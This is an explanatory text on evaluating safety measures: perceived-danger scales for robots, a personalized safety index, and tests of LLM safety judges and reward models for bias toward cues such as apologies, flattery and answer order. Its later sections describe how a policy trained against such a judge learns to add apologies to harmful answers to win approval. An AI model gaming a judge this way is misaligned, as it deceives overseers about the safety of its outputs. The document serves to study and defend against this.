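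### Asking people how safe they feel

The direct way to measure perceived safety is to ask people. Robotics researchers most often use the perceived-safety questionnaire from Godspeed, a series of scales that Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009. People rate their emotional state on three five-point scales: anxious to relaxed, agitated to calm, and quiescent to surprised. Scorers have to reverse the last scale because "surprised" is at its high end.

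All three items are about emotion, and none is about whether the robot could hurt anyone. A factory worker might be relaxed beside a robot arm they know could break their wrist. Surprise is also ambiguous, because people can be pleasantly surprised.

Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025), in *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, set out to cover more than emotion. They define perceived danger as the anticipation of harmful consequences from dealing with something, whether the encounter is real or imagined. Starting with 22 questions, which 340 people answered about videos of robots, they kept 12, three on each of four subjects:

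- **Affective states:** how nervous, anxious and stressed the person would feel.
- **Physical vulnerability:** how exposed to injury they would be, how severe the injury might be, and how likely the robot was to cause pain.
- **Ominousness:** how menacing, threatening and intimidating the robot was.
- **Cognitive readiness:** how alert, vigilant and cautious they would be.

Each answer is on a six-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely", and the overall score is the average of all 12. Answers from a second sample of 159 people had the same structure.

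The new scale also did better than Godspeed in a direct comparison. In one experiment, 104 people rated three videos on both scales and then ranked the robots by danger. In another, 124 people did the same but ranked them by safety. Scores on the two scales were strongly correlated, at about −0.7, with the negative sign reflecting that one measures danger and the other safety. The Perceived Danger scale predicted the rankings better in both experiments, even though ranking by safety might have favored Godspeed.

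Molan and colleagues then tried the scale with a real robot. Spot, a four-legged machine with an arm, took a screwdriver from a pegboard, walked toward a person and dropped the screwdriver about a meter in front of them. It walked at 0.5 meters per second in one trial and 2 meters per second in the other. The 21 participants rated the fast robot as more dangerous, with an average of 2.37 compared with 2.09 for the slow one, a small but statistically significant difference. The robot was never on a collision course and had several fail-safes, and the researchers had told participants so.

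The scale measures beliefs about risk, even with questions such as "How likely was the robot to cause pain?" that could be mistaken for measures of actual risk. Molan and colleagues make this point, citing research in which new drivers crashed more often after skid training, possibly because it made them feel safer. People who already disliked robots tended to give higher danger scores, so an evaluator comparing two groups should check that their attitudes toward robots are similar.

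The overall score can also fall either because people feel less threatened or because they are less alert, which is not necessarily an improvement beside a heavy machine. Reporting the four subjects separately avoids confusing the two. Like Godspeed, the scale is answered only once, after the encounter, so it doesn't show which moment worried people.

### Reading the body instead

Heart rate and skin conductance, which rises as people sweat, can in principle fill that gap, because a sensor records them continuously. Akalin and colleagues compared these signals with people's own ratings in their experiment with 27 participants. Each participant played a quiz with Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 meters tall. The robot behaved normally at first, but in later rounds it belittled people's answers, moved unpredictably, came close and demanded answers every second and a half, or stopped understanding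 speech. After each round, the participants rated how safe they felt on a five-point scale.

The average rating was 3.70 when the robot behaved normally and 2.97 when it came close and pressed for answers. It was lowest, at 2.90, when the speech recognition failed, although mishearing a quiz answer does not make a collision more likely. This is partly because the questionnaire also covers whether the robot is reliable and whether the person feels in control. A low score on such a broad scale may reflect frustration more than fear.

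The participants also wore a wristband that measured skin conductance and the time between heartbeats, and a camera recorded their faces. Akalin and colleagues labeled each round "high" or "low" according to whether the person's safety rating was above or below their own average. They then trained two standard classification programs to predict the label. The programs were right 79% and 70% of the time using the wristband data, and 56% and 57% of the time using facial expressions. The facial-expression results are not much better than chance if the two labels were about equally common.

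The wristband looks like the better instrument, but there are reasons for caution. The researchers discarded 11 of the 27 people's signals because of poor quality. The camera filmed faces from the corner of the room, which put facial expressions at a disadvantage. The programs also used overlapping stretches of signal, each about a minute long. If the test stretches were chosen at random, each program had already trained on nearly identical data from the same person, and its accuracy for someone new could be much lower.

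Heart rate alone would have been misleading. On average it was highest in the first round, which people rated safest, and it fell as the session went on. Akalin and colleagues suggest it fell because the novelty was wearing off. Fear can raise heart rate, but so can excitement or effort.

Because the programs learned to predict questionnaire answers, they can't correct those answers. They are best used to spare people from answering the same questions every few minutes, or to find the moment in a run when something changed.

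### One formula for two quantities

Some researchers want a single number that combines physical and perceived safety. The safety index from *FRESHR-GSI* is a clear example, and it also shows what goes wrong:

Index = [(distance − stopping distance − minimum distance) / (safe distance − minimum distance)]^ρ

The result is limited to the range from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest. The exponent ρ represents how a particular person perceives closeness. A low value means they tolerate a nearby robot, and a high value means they want more room.

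Suppose a robot is 1.5 meters from a person and approaching at 0.75 meters per second. Its maximum deceleration is 1 meter per second squared, the minimum distance is 0.46 meters and the safe distance is 3.7 meters. The stopping distance is 0.28 meters, so the top of the fraction is 1.5 − 0.28 − 0.46, or 0.76. The bottom is 3.7 − 0.46, or 3.24. Dividing gives about 0.23, which is the index when the personal parameter is 1. The index is the square root of that fraction, about 0.48, when the parameter is 0.5, and the square, about 0.05, when it is 2.

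In all three cases, the robot is in the same place, moves at the same speed, and has the same physical margin. The table repeats the calculation for two slower speeds, still at 1.5 meters.

| Approach speed | Time-to-collision | Stopping distance | Index, ρ = 0.5 | Index, ρ = 1 | Index, ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 5 s | 0.05 m | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 m/s | 3 s | 0.13 m | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
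| 0.75 m/s | 2 s | 0.28 m | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

When ρ is 1, slowing the robot from 0.75 to 0.3 meters per second raises the index by less than 0.1. Lowering ρ from 1 to 0.5 raises it by 0.25 without changing the robot. A developer who used a personalized index as a reward could therefore raise that reward more by making people comfortable than by slowing the robot. If a friendly light led people to tolerate the robot at close range, their fitted ρ would fall and their index would rise, with no change in the chance of a collision.

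A measure of actual risk should keep the parameter fixed for everyone. *FRESHR-GSI* does this by setting it to 1 when assessing safety. Even then, the index is partly psychological, because its distances of 0.46 and 3.7 meters come from research on how much space people like to keep between themselves and others, not from injury data. The formula also leaves out the robot's reaction time. Including a half-second delay lowers the index in the worked example from 0.23 to 0.12. An evaluator who wants only the physical part may prefer to record the margin in meters.

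### A robot that carries people

*Integrating Perceptions* (Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi, 2025) tested the index in a simulated medical evacuation with 61 people, mostly students with an average age of 20. A wheeled robot drove an 11-meter route between a casualty and an ambulance point. Thirty-one participants played the casualty and rode on a platform that the robot moved. The other 30 were bystanders who watched from along the route.

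The robot either drove itself at 0.3 or 0.75 meters per second, or was steered remotely at 0.5 by a person without the participants' knowledge. Each participant experienced all three modes twice, in random order, and answered questions about safety, emotions and trust after every trial. A depth camera and other sensors recorded the robot's distance and speed. Pandey and colleagues then looked for the value of the personal parameter that brought each person's index closest to their ratings of the robot's approach. They used the approach because the person stayed in view of the sensors throughout, so the ratings and the physical data covered the same few seconds.

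| Average result | Bystanders | People being carried |
|---|---|---|
| Overall safety rating (1–7) | 5.46 | 4.23 |
| Safety rating by part of the trial (1–5) | 4.29 | 3.85 |
| The same rating, first and second trial in each mode | 4.29, then 4.30 | 3.58, then 4.11 |
| Trust in the robot (1–5) | 4.19 | 3.20 |
| Fitted personal parameter | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Fitted index (0–1) | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Fitted index, first and second trial in each mode | 0.94, then 0.94 | 0.88, then 0.83 |

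Bystanders felt safer than the people being carried, on both kinds of rating. Yet the people being carried had a much lower personal parameter, which Pandey and colleagues at one point interpret as a sign that they felt safer. The parameter is more likely low because the robot had to come right up to them. Their ratings were only a little lower than the bystanders' despite the much shorter distance, and the formula can reproduce that only with a low parameter. The parameter measures tolerance of closeness, and someone can tolerate a nearby robot but still feel less safe than a person standing further away.

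The results on repeated exposure are harder to accept. The fitted index for people being carried fell from 0.88 to 0.83 between the first and second trials, and the paper concludes that repeated exposure made them feel less safe. But their own ratings rose from 3.58 to 4.11 out of 5, and people's direct answers are better evidence of how they felt than a fitted score. If each person's parameter stayed the same across both trials, the index could only have fallen because the recorded distances or speeds changed, so the drop would reflect the robot's behavior rather than a change in how people felt.

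The index also correlated with overall safety ratings, at 0.45 for bystanders and 0.51 for people being carried. Some agreement was inevitable because the index had already been fitted to other safety ratings from the same trials. Among people being carried, the index correlated most strongly with feeling relaxed (0.69), and it also correlated with trusting the robot to keep performing well (0.49). Among bystanders, the strongest correlations were with feeling calm (0.61) and believing that the robot had completed its task (0.53).

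Pandey and colleagues also grouped people with similar scores. They found five groups among the bystanders and four among those being carried, with one person in each role who fit no group. They suggest that a robot could adapt to these groups. Some groups contain only two or three people, so it would be worth repeating the analysis on a larger sample first.

The study pooled its three operating modes and published no separate results for them. Its design was well suited to testing whether people felt safer with the slow robot than the fast one, and whether that difference matched the physical margin, but the pooled results can't show either. The trials also included no real danger against which to check the index. Other researchers can still use the procedure of collecting a rating and a physical measurement for the same part of the same trial.

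### When slowing down looks worse

In a manufacturing study, *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction*, Lopez, Aycard and colleagues (2026) had 111 people interact with a robot arm that moved out of their way. The study's four conditions combined two speeds with two distances. The arm either slowed down or sped up during the avoidance movement, and either kept close to the person or left more room. The controller always planned a path that ended with the arm at rest, so that it should already have stopped if a collision occurred.

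Participants rated the arm on ten pairs of opposite adjectives, using four-point scales. They rated it more hesitant when it slowed down (about 2.5 on average) than when it sped up (about 2.2). They also rated it weaker, more fragile and rougher when it slowed down. The difference in roughness was only about 0.1 points (p = 0.037). With ten scales, at least one result that strong would occur by chance fairly often, so the roughness result is weaker evidence than the hesitancy result (p < 0.001).

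Distance had little effect on most of the ratings. People tended to rate the arm as more polite when it stayed farther away, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Neither speed nor distance changed how demanding people found the task.

If a developer collected these participants' preferences for confident, smooth motion, a reward model trained on them would probably learn to favor speeding up near people and learn very little about keeping a distance. Yet distance directly determines the physical margin, and stopping distance grows with the square of speed.

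However, Lopez and colleagues didn't ask anyone how safe the arm seemed, and they leave perceived safety for future work. In other experiments, people rated Spot as more dangerous when it moved faster, and they ranked an arm that slowed down on a fixed path as the safest of four. An arm can look both confident and frightening, so ratings of smoothness or confidence are a poor substitute for asking people how safe it seems.

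### A recording template

For every trial, the evaluator should keep one row with both measurements in it:

- the version of the system, the condition and the person's identification number
- the order of the trial in the session, because people get used to robots
- any contact or injury, with its severity
- the smallest physical margin and lowest time-to-collision, calculated the same way for everyone
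- an expert hazard label, if distance and speed don't capture the danger
- the person's safety rating for that same part of the trial, on a scale chosen in advance

People should rate safety before they see the physical measurements, and whoever labels the hazards shouldn't see the ratings. For a language model, each row holds the prompt, the answer, the test result or content label, and a rating of how safe the answer would be to follow.

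The next step is to calculate the correlation between the physical measurement and the rating within each condition. Six invented trials show why it's a mistake to pool the conditions. In this example, a margin under 0.7 meters counts as risky, and a rating of at least 3 out of 5 counts as feeling safe.

| Trial | Motion | Smallest margin | Safety rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smooth | 0.2 m | 3 | Risky but felt safe |
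| 2 | Smooth | 0.4 m | 4 | Risky but felt safe |
| 3 | Smooth | 0.6 m | 5 | Risky but felt safe |
| 4 | Jerky | 0.8 m | 1 | Safe but felt unsafe |
| 5 | Jerky | 1.0 m | 2 | Safe but felt unsafe |
| 6 | Jerky | 1.2 m | 3 | Measures agree |

Within each style of motion, the correlation between distance and perceived safety is +1, so people felt safer when the robot gave them more room. They also rated smooth motion as much safer. Pooling all six trials mixes these two effects and gives a correlation of −0.38, which misleadingly suggests that people feel less safe with more room. Reporting the correlation and average rating for each style separates the effects.

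If each person takes part in several trials, the analysis should also account for some people giving high ratings to everything. Akalin and colleagues used repeated-measures correlation, which measures how each person's answers move together across conditions. They found, for example, a correlation of 0.78 between ratings of comfort and perceived safety. The same method works with a physical measurement in place of one of the ratings.

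A low correlation between physical risk and people's ratings may only mean that the physical measurement barely changed. If a robot always stops 2 meters away, that margin can't explain differences in the ratings. The evaluator should vary the margin on purpose, within limits that keep participants safe.

A high correlation isn't enough either. In the invented trials, the correlation is perfect within each condition, yet the two measures disagree on five trials out of six. The evaluator also has to count the disagreements, using thresholds set before the trials begin. The two kinds of disagreement need separate totals, because a safe robot that alarms people and a risky one that reassures them need different corrections. The evaluator should then review each trial that was risky but felt safe, starting with those that could have caused the worst injuries. Even if none occur in 200 trials,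 their true rate could be as high as 1.5%.

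## Testing a judge or reward model by changing only the cue

Trials that were risky but felt safe show that a robot can look safe when it isn't, but not which feature reassured people. A robot that moved smoothly may also have been quieter or better lit. To identify the feature, an evaluator changes one at a time, keeps the risk the same and checks whether the verdict changes. The same test works on a person, a judge model or a reward model.

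### Building the pairs

The evaluator needs a list of candidate cues. Good sources include observers' comments and earlier research, which has looked at apologies, citations, length and bulleted lists. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes an automated method that found six candidates from a reward model's responses to altered answers. The list needs revising for each new use because the relevance of these attributes varies between datasets (*BiasReducer*, 2026).

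For each cue, the evaluator then takes these steps:

1. Make cue pairs, in which both versions carry the same risk and only one has the cue.
2. Make risk pairs, in which one version is more dangerous and the cue is either in both or in neither.
3. Make neutral edits, such as adding an unrelated sentence of about the same length, to learn whether any change at all moves the score.
4. Randomize the order. A judge model that compares two answers should see every pair both ways round. If people rate clips one at a time, different people should see the two versions, since anyone who sees both may guess the purpose of the test.
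5. Submit some items again unchanged, to learn how often the verdict changes by itself.
6. Compare the effect of the cue with the effect of the risk.

The test needs the risk pairs even though the worry is about the cue, because a useless judge that gave every answer the same score would pass the cue pairs perfectly.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose a reward model scores four versions of the same behavior:

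| | No cue | Cue | Effect of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1.0 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Safer | 1.8 | 2.9 | +1.1 |
| Effect of lower risk | +0.8 | +0.7 | |

On average, the cue adds 1.15 to the reward and lower risk adds 0.75. The reward model responds to risk, so anyone who tested only the risk pairs would conclude that it works. But the cue raises the reward about one and a half times as much as lower risk does, and the risky behavior with the cue (2.2) scores higher than the safer behavior without it (1.8). Under the logistic formula with a choice sensitivity of 1, this 0.4 difference means the risky version wins 60% of comparisons. When neither version has the cue, the safer one wins 69%.

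The safer behavior with the cue scores highest, so a policy that can combine the two will learn to do so. A problem arises when it can't, as with the robot that looks jerky because it brakes early for blind corners. If a policy starts out choosing equally between the risky behavior with the cue and the safer behavior without it, the idealized training formula with b = 3 raises its rate of choosing the risky one to 77%.

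Scores from different reward models have no common unit, so a cue effect of 1.15 means little by itself. The evaluator has to compare it with the effect of a known difference in risk. Almost any cue will outweigh a trivial reduction in risk, so the evaluator should include some differences serious enough that no cue ought to outweigh them.

If the neutral sentence raises scores by 0.2, only about 0.95 of the 1.15 is due to the cue itself. Averages can hide bad cases, so it also helps to count the sets of four in which the risky version with the cue scores higher than the safer version without one. A reward model with a small average cue effect could still reverse the order in the few situations where people are most likely to get hurt.

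### The same test for a robot

For robots, recordings provide the cleanest cue pairs. The evaluator renders one trajectory with and without a signal light and asks observers how safe each version looks. The path, speed and distance from the person are identical, so any difference in ratings comes from the light. The comparison isolates appearance only in a recording, because a readable signal in a real corridor may also lower the risk.

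Speed is harder to vary because it changes the stopping distance. One solution is to change how gradually the robot speeds up and slows down while it is far from anyone, and to keep its speed and path the same whenever a person is close enough to be hit. The smallest physical margin then stays the same in every version, and the evaluator should confirm this by calculating it for each clip.

Each risk pair needs two clips that look alike but in which the robots differ in braking strength. Suppose a robot approaches a person at 0.75 meters per second from 1 meter away, with a reaction time of half a second. If it can decelerate at 1 meter per second squared, it would stop 34 centimeters short of the person. With brakes half as strong, it would stop 6 centimeters short. The two videos are the same as long as neither robot brakes during the clip.

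Observers can't be expected to tell these robots apart unless the evaluator gives them the braking figures. A reward model that receives only the video must give both robots the same score, so its risk effect for braking is zero until a developer adds braking data to its input.

### Eleven judges and five superficial changes

Language models are easier to test at scale, since adding a sentence to an answer takes almost no effort. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran the cue half of the test on 11 judge models from five families, none newer than July 2024. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts, five language models answered them, and the researchers grouped the answers into 2,303 pairs. Two of the answering models, Command R and Mistral 8x7b, were also judges. Half of the pairs concerned child sexual abuse, and the rest covered sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm.

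They tried five changes, which they call artifacts: adding an apology, citing a made-up source, ending with a friendly offer of more help, rewording the answer to make it longer, and swapping the order of the two answers.

In the tie test, the judge compared an answer with an altered copy of itself, so the right verdict was a tie. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the altered copy minus the percentage in which it chose the original. It runs from −100 to 100, and a judge that guesses evenly gets 0, the same score as one that always calls a tie. The other test used pairs of answers from two different models. The researchers altered every answer from one model and measured how much that model's win rate changed.

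The table gives the apology results for five of the 11 judges, next to how often each judge agreed with the human annotators about which answer was safer.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Apology, tie test | Apology, realistic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | +97 | +15 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | +66 | +6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 70% | +46 | +4 |
| Command R Plus | 62% | −2 | +1 |
| Command R | 62% | −49 | −8 |

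Across all 11 judges, the apology effect in the tie test ranged from −49 to 97 (the paper's summary rounds the top figure to 98%). Command R was the only judge that strongly favored answers without apologies. This is also an error, because the apology doesn't change the rest of the answer.

The effect shrank to between −8 and 15 points when the two answers really differed. This makes sense because the judge has only the apology to decide on in the tie test. The result for answers that really differ is the better guide to how much the cue distorts a comparison between models, and the effect there is still large. A shift of 15 points would turn an even contest into a 65–35 win, and nine of the 11 judges moved by more than 2 points.

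Order mattered even more in the realistic pairs, where Claude 3 Haiku showed a 29-point preference for whichever answer came second. The longer wording moved no judge by more than about 2 points in those pairs, and in the tie test most judges that reacted to it preferred the shorter version. These results differ from the common expectation that judges reward long answers. In earlier studies, the longer answers often also contained more information. The made-up source did not significantly increase any judge's preference for an answer and reduced it for several, for reasons the paper leaves open.

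A judge's agreement with human annotators did not predict how it reacted to apologies. Llama 3 70B agreed with the annotators more often than any other single judge, and it strongly favored apologies. Command R Plus tied for the lowest agreement rate and barely reacted to them. Command R had the same agreement rate but reacted strongly against apologies, which no other judge did.

If 80% of the safe answers in a test set open with an apology, a judge can agree with people most of the time by looking for apologies. Its agreement rate then doesn't show how it would rate a harmful answer that apologizes. Developers need to measure both, but Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* that they rarely have more than the agreement rate.

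The study never varied the risk while holding the cue fixed, so it can't show how the apology's effect compares with that of a known difference in harm. The annotators, unlike the judge models, also had detailed training in what counts as safe, and this difference may have lowered the agreement figures.

### What a panel of judges improves

If judges have different weaknesses, a majority vote might cancel them out. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried three panels: the larger model from each family, the smaller model from each family, and a hand-picked group of three. For the hand-picked panel, they chose Command R Plus because it resisted cues, and Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet because they agreed well with people and had opposite order biases.

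All three panels agreed with the annotators 70% or 71% of the time. This was an improvement for the small models, none of which exceeded 69% alone. The hand-picked panel was the least sensitive to the artifacts, and much less sensitive than a typical single judge, but apologies and order still affected its judgments. Two of its three members strongly favored apologies, so a majority vote was unlikely to remove that preference.

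Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, show why panels of judges help less than expected. Five judges who are each right 70% of the time, and whose errors are independent, would reach the right majority verdict 84% of the time. But when Yang and colleagues polled the same judge model several times, the correlations between its errors ranged from 0.66 to 0.97 on one test set. Predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points. Panels that mixed models from different families also gained less than independence would predict. These tests measured the general quality of answers rather than safety specifically, but the same arithmetic applies to safety judgments.

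Adding judges to a panel therefore helps little unless they fail on different items. Before forming a panel, an evaluator can run the cue pairs on each candidate separately and pick judges whose errors go in opposite directions, as they did in the hand-picked panel for order. For apologies, only one of the 11 judges clearly leaned the other way, and it tied for the lowest agreement with people.

### Have newer judges improved?

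Many judges have changed their verdicts when only the cue changed, although the results differ a great deal between judges. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) took 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals and added short fixed passages that changed how a reply sounded, leaving the original text intact. The table shows each judge model's worst result on the harmful replies, as a share of the replies it had correctly labeled unsafe. The last column shows how often the judge gave inconsistent verdicts when given the same reply three times.

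| Judge | Largest share of correct verdicts lost | Self-contradiction on repeats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, told to grade content only | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The repeats show that DeepSeek-Chat's result in the table can't be distinguished from its ordinary noise. It lost 3.5% of its correct verdicts, more than Qwen-Plus did, but its verdicts changed more often than that with no edit at all. The cue clearly affected GPT-4o-mini. In its worst case, 58 verdicts moved from unsafe to safe and only 2 moved the other way, whereas random changes would have gone in both directions about equally. Taking the majority of three verdicts barely helped, because most of the errors recurred each time.

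Companies use both Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b to filter harmful text, so a purpose-built filter can be either fragile or very steady. Some additions even made judges stricter. Two of them led Claude Haiku 4.5 to catch ten harmful replies it had missed in their plain form.

The two rows for GPT-4o-mini differ only in the instructions. The original instructions already told the model to judge the content and ignore the tone. A shorter version, which asked only whether specific and usable harmful content was present, cut the loss by more than a factor of ten. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had similarly recommended asking a judge whether an answer contains a particular kind of harm instead of which answer is safer. Changing the instructions is easy, so it is worth trying before anything else.

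Two people checked 100 of the changed verdicts and found that the judge was wrong in 90 and the original label was wrong in the other ten. But the judges were all small or mid-sized models, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024.

The risk half of the test has revealed different weaknesses. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software from the research organization RAND that makes both kinds of edit. It changes an answer's layout, wording or length, which should not affect the verdict, and it rewrites answers to break the rules, which should change the verdict. In one trial, judges read records of an AI agent at work, which the software had edited either to comply with the rules or to violate them. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 15 of 16 compliant records correctly but only 11 of 16 violating ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 12 of the compliant records and 14 of the violating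 ones correctly. Claude missed more violations and Gemini raised more false alarms, but a single accuracy figure would not show this difference because both were right on 26 of 32 records. With so few records, the difference could be partly luck.

A judge may also fail to use the risk information it is given. Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judges and found that they could use new facts in the prompt, but mostly kept their verdicts when those facts or a new definition of safety conflicted with their existing assumptions. Risk pairs should therefore include cases where the danger depends on the situation. For example, advice to serve whole blueberries is fine for an adult but dangerous for a one-year-old, so a good judge should score it differently in the two cases.

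The wording of the judge's instructions can also act as a cue. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) kept an agent's behavior fixed and changed the safety policy that the judge had to apply. Loosening the policy changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts of four small judges, almost always toward "safe", as it should. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning also changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes seen on identical repeats. A much larger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no such excess. Larger models seem to help here, although Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found no reliable advantage for size among the 2024 judges.

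Answer order still affects newer judges. In Yang and colleagues' tests, swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of the verdicts of the weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and 14.7% of those of the far more accurate MiniMax-M2.7. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also reports that leading reward models remained highly susceptible to several of the 12 biases it tested.

### When an edit changes more than the cue

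All of these results depend on the edit changing only what it was supposed to change. Zhou and colleagues left the original text untouched, which helps, but an added passage can itself make a claim. They therefore separated additions that only commented on the answer from additions that asserted something new. Commentary made 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's wrong, while new claims did so for 6.2% and 5.3%. So most of the effect came from edits that arguably changed more than style. The effect of commentary alone was small enough that they call it suggestive.

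Fixed additions also don't work for cues such as warmth or technical vocabulary, which run through a whole answer. A language model has to rewrite the text to change those cues, and it tends to tidy up other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting the text twice.

They tested a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a movie review begins with a vowel, and added typos to the reviews that began with one. One such review got a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the spelling, without being asked, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that the opening vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again, and the reward stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites are spelled correctly, so comparing them isolates the effect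 of the vowel, which is zero.

For an answer that starts out with the cue, the estimate is:

Effect of the cue = score after two rewrites − score after one rewrite

If an answer starts without the cue, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it, so the second rewrite's score is subtracted from the first's. Averaging over many answers gives the causal effect of the cue on the reward, which is the change in score if only the cue changed. Answers that start with the cue and answers that start without it can be worth reporting separately, because adding an apology may change the score by a different amount than removing one.

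Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average if the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to the effect of the cue. In the typo test, as they added more typos, the estimate from the double rewrite stayed near zero, while the estimate from the single rewrite moved further from zero.

Safety tests may well break the condition about direction. A language model asked to make a harmful answer sound more caring might also remove some of the harm, and nothing would prompt it to restore that harm when reversing the rewrite. Dev and colleagues had a related problem when their software had to make an agent's record worse. The editing model's safety training interfered, and people had to correct 14 of 16 records by hand. They corrected two when the software had to make a record better. Someone should therefore read a sample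 of the rewrites and apply a content label to both versions to check that the harmful part is still there.

For several leading reward models, the double rewrite showed a much smaller effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers. Much of the apparent preference for length came from other features that long answers share, which fits the weak length effect among Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's judges. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

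Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used the same method to test four reward models and three judge models on five cues: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They also asked people to choose between the two versions, since a preference for lists isn't an error if readers find lists easier to use. Averaged over the cues, the models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. The judge models chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time.

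People's preferences are a sensible baseline for style but can be a bad one for safety, because people may be misled by the same cue as the reward model. If both prefer the robot that moves smoothly, comparing them will show perfect agreement and miss the problem. For a cue pair with equal risk, the baseline should be equal safety scores, whatever people prefer.

### Looking for the cause in the training data

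When a judge reacts to a cue, an evaluator can often find the reason in its training data. For a classifier, the evaluator counts how often each label occurs with and without the cue. If any combination is missing or rare, the classifier has had few or no examples in which relying on the cue would give the wrong label.

In August 2026, Feng, Zang and colleagues found such a cell in WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset for training safety classifiers (*When Refusal Looks Safe*). Of the dataset's 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, 10,651 are refusals, and all of them are labeled "unharmful". In another dataset, GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals (about 0.6%) are labeled "harmful".

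Developers often get their harmless responses from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and their harmful responses from models without that training, which don't. Even if every label is correct, a classifier can't learn from WildGuardMix that a response may contain both a refusal and something dangerous, because the dataset has no such example. Feng and colleagues found that when refusal language accompanied harmful content, classifiers trained on these two datasets were more likely to miss the harmful content than classifiers trained on a dataset with more varied safe answers. The classifiers also differed in other ways, so this comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

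For preference data, the evaluator instead takes the pairs in which only one answer has the cue and calculates how often people chose that answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for 2,500 pairs from the training data for their four reward models. People had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. Such an imbalance shows that a reward model could have learned the cue from the data. It doesn't show that the cue caused people's choices, since the answers with lists may also have been better organized.

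The audit is much more informative when the same answers also have safety ratings. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) uses 26,804 comparisons of medical answers by more than 736 clinicians, who also rated answers for accuracy and harmlessness. With such ratings, an auditor can also count how often the preferred answer was rated less safe than the rejected one, and how often it was rated no safer. Either count can be high even when every rater is an expert.

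In their data, differences in length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than differences in accuracy and harmlessness did. A reward model trained on those preferences would therefore learn at least as much about presentation as about safety. The clinicians weren't necessarily fooled by presentation, because clarity and completeness matter in a medical answer. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, received failing harmlessness ratings 18% of the time, compared with 6.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked near the bottom in preference. The models did not all answer the same questions, so we can't use these rates to rank them by safety.

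When the audit finds an empty cell, the obvious repair is to fill it with counterexamples, and this belongs with the other changes to the feedback. The cue pairs used in the test should stay out of the new training data, because a reward model trained on them will pass the test whether or not it still favors the cue.

### When a cue is worth using

A serious objection is that an apology usually does accompany a safe answer, so a judge that takes it into account is using evidence it should not ignore. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers to dangerous requests. Half are real refusals, and 450 of those apologize. The other half are harmful, and only 5 of those apologize. An answer with an apology is then safe 99% of the time, and a judge that checked only for an apology would be right about 945 of the 1,000 answers, which is better than many judges that read the content.

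Relying on the cue is good enough for some purposes. Someone with an hour to review 1,000 answers should probably begin with the ones that don't apologize. The cue is useful as long as the answers come from the same source as those used to measure its reliability and nothing in that source has adapted to the judge. A reviewer who can easily read the content needs the cue less. Some cues also deserve credit because they reduce risk themselves. A robot's signal light may do this, and if it does, the evaluator should be able to show a lower collision rate.

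The cue loses its value as soon as developers use the judge's scores to select answers. This can happen without training. Some developers have a model write many answers and keep the one with the highest score. In the example, 1% of harmful answers apologize. If the model writes 100 harmful answers to a request, there is a 63% chance that at least one apologizes, and the judge will pick that one.

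Training a policy to win the example judge's approval makes the judge less accurate, even though the judge itself doesn't change. At first, the judge approves 455 of the 1,000 answers. It approves any of the others once an apology is added, but removing their harmful content doesn't change its verdict, so the policy learns to apologize. After training, all 1,000 answers contain an apology and the judge approves all of them. Half are still harmful, so the judge is right about 500 answers, down from 945.

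## Testing whether a high score still means low risk after training

A reward model can pass every test on ordinary behavior and still fail on a policy trained against it, as the judge in the apology example did. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those that score well by mistake.

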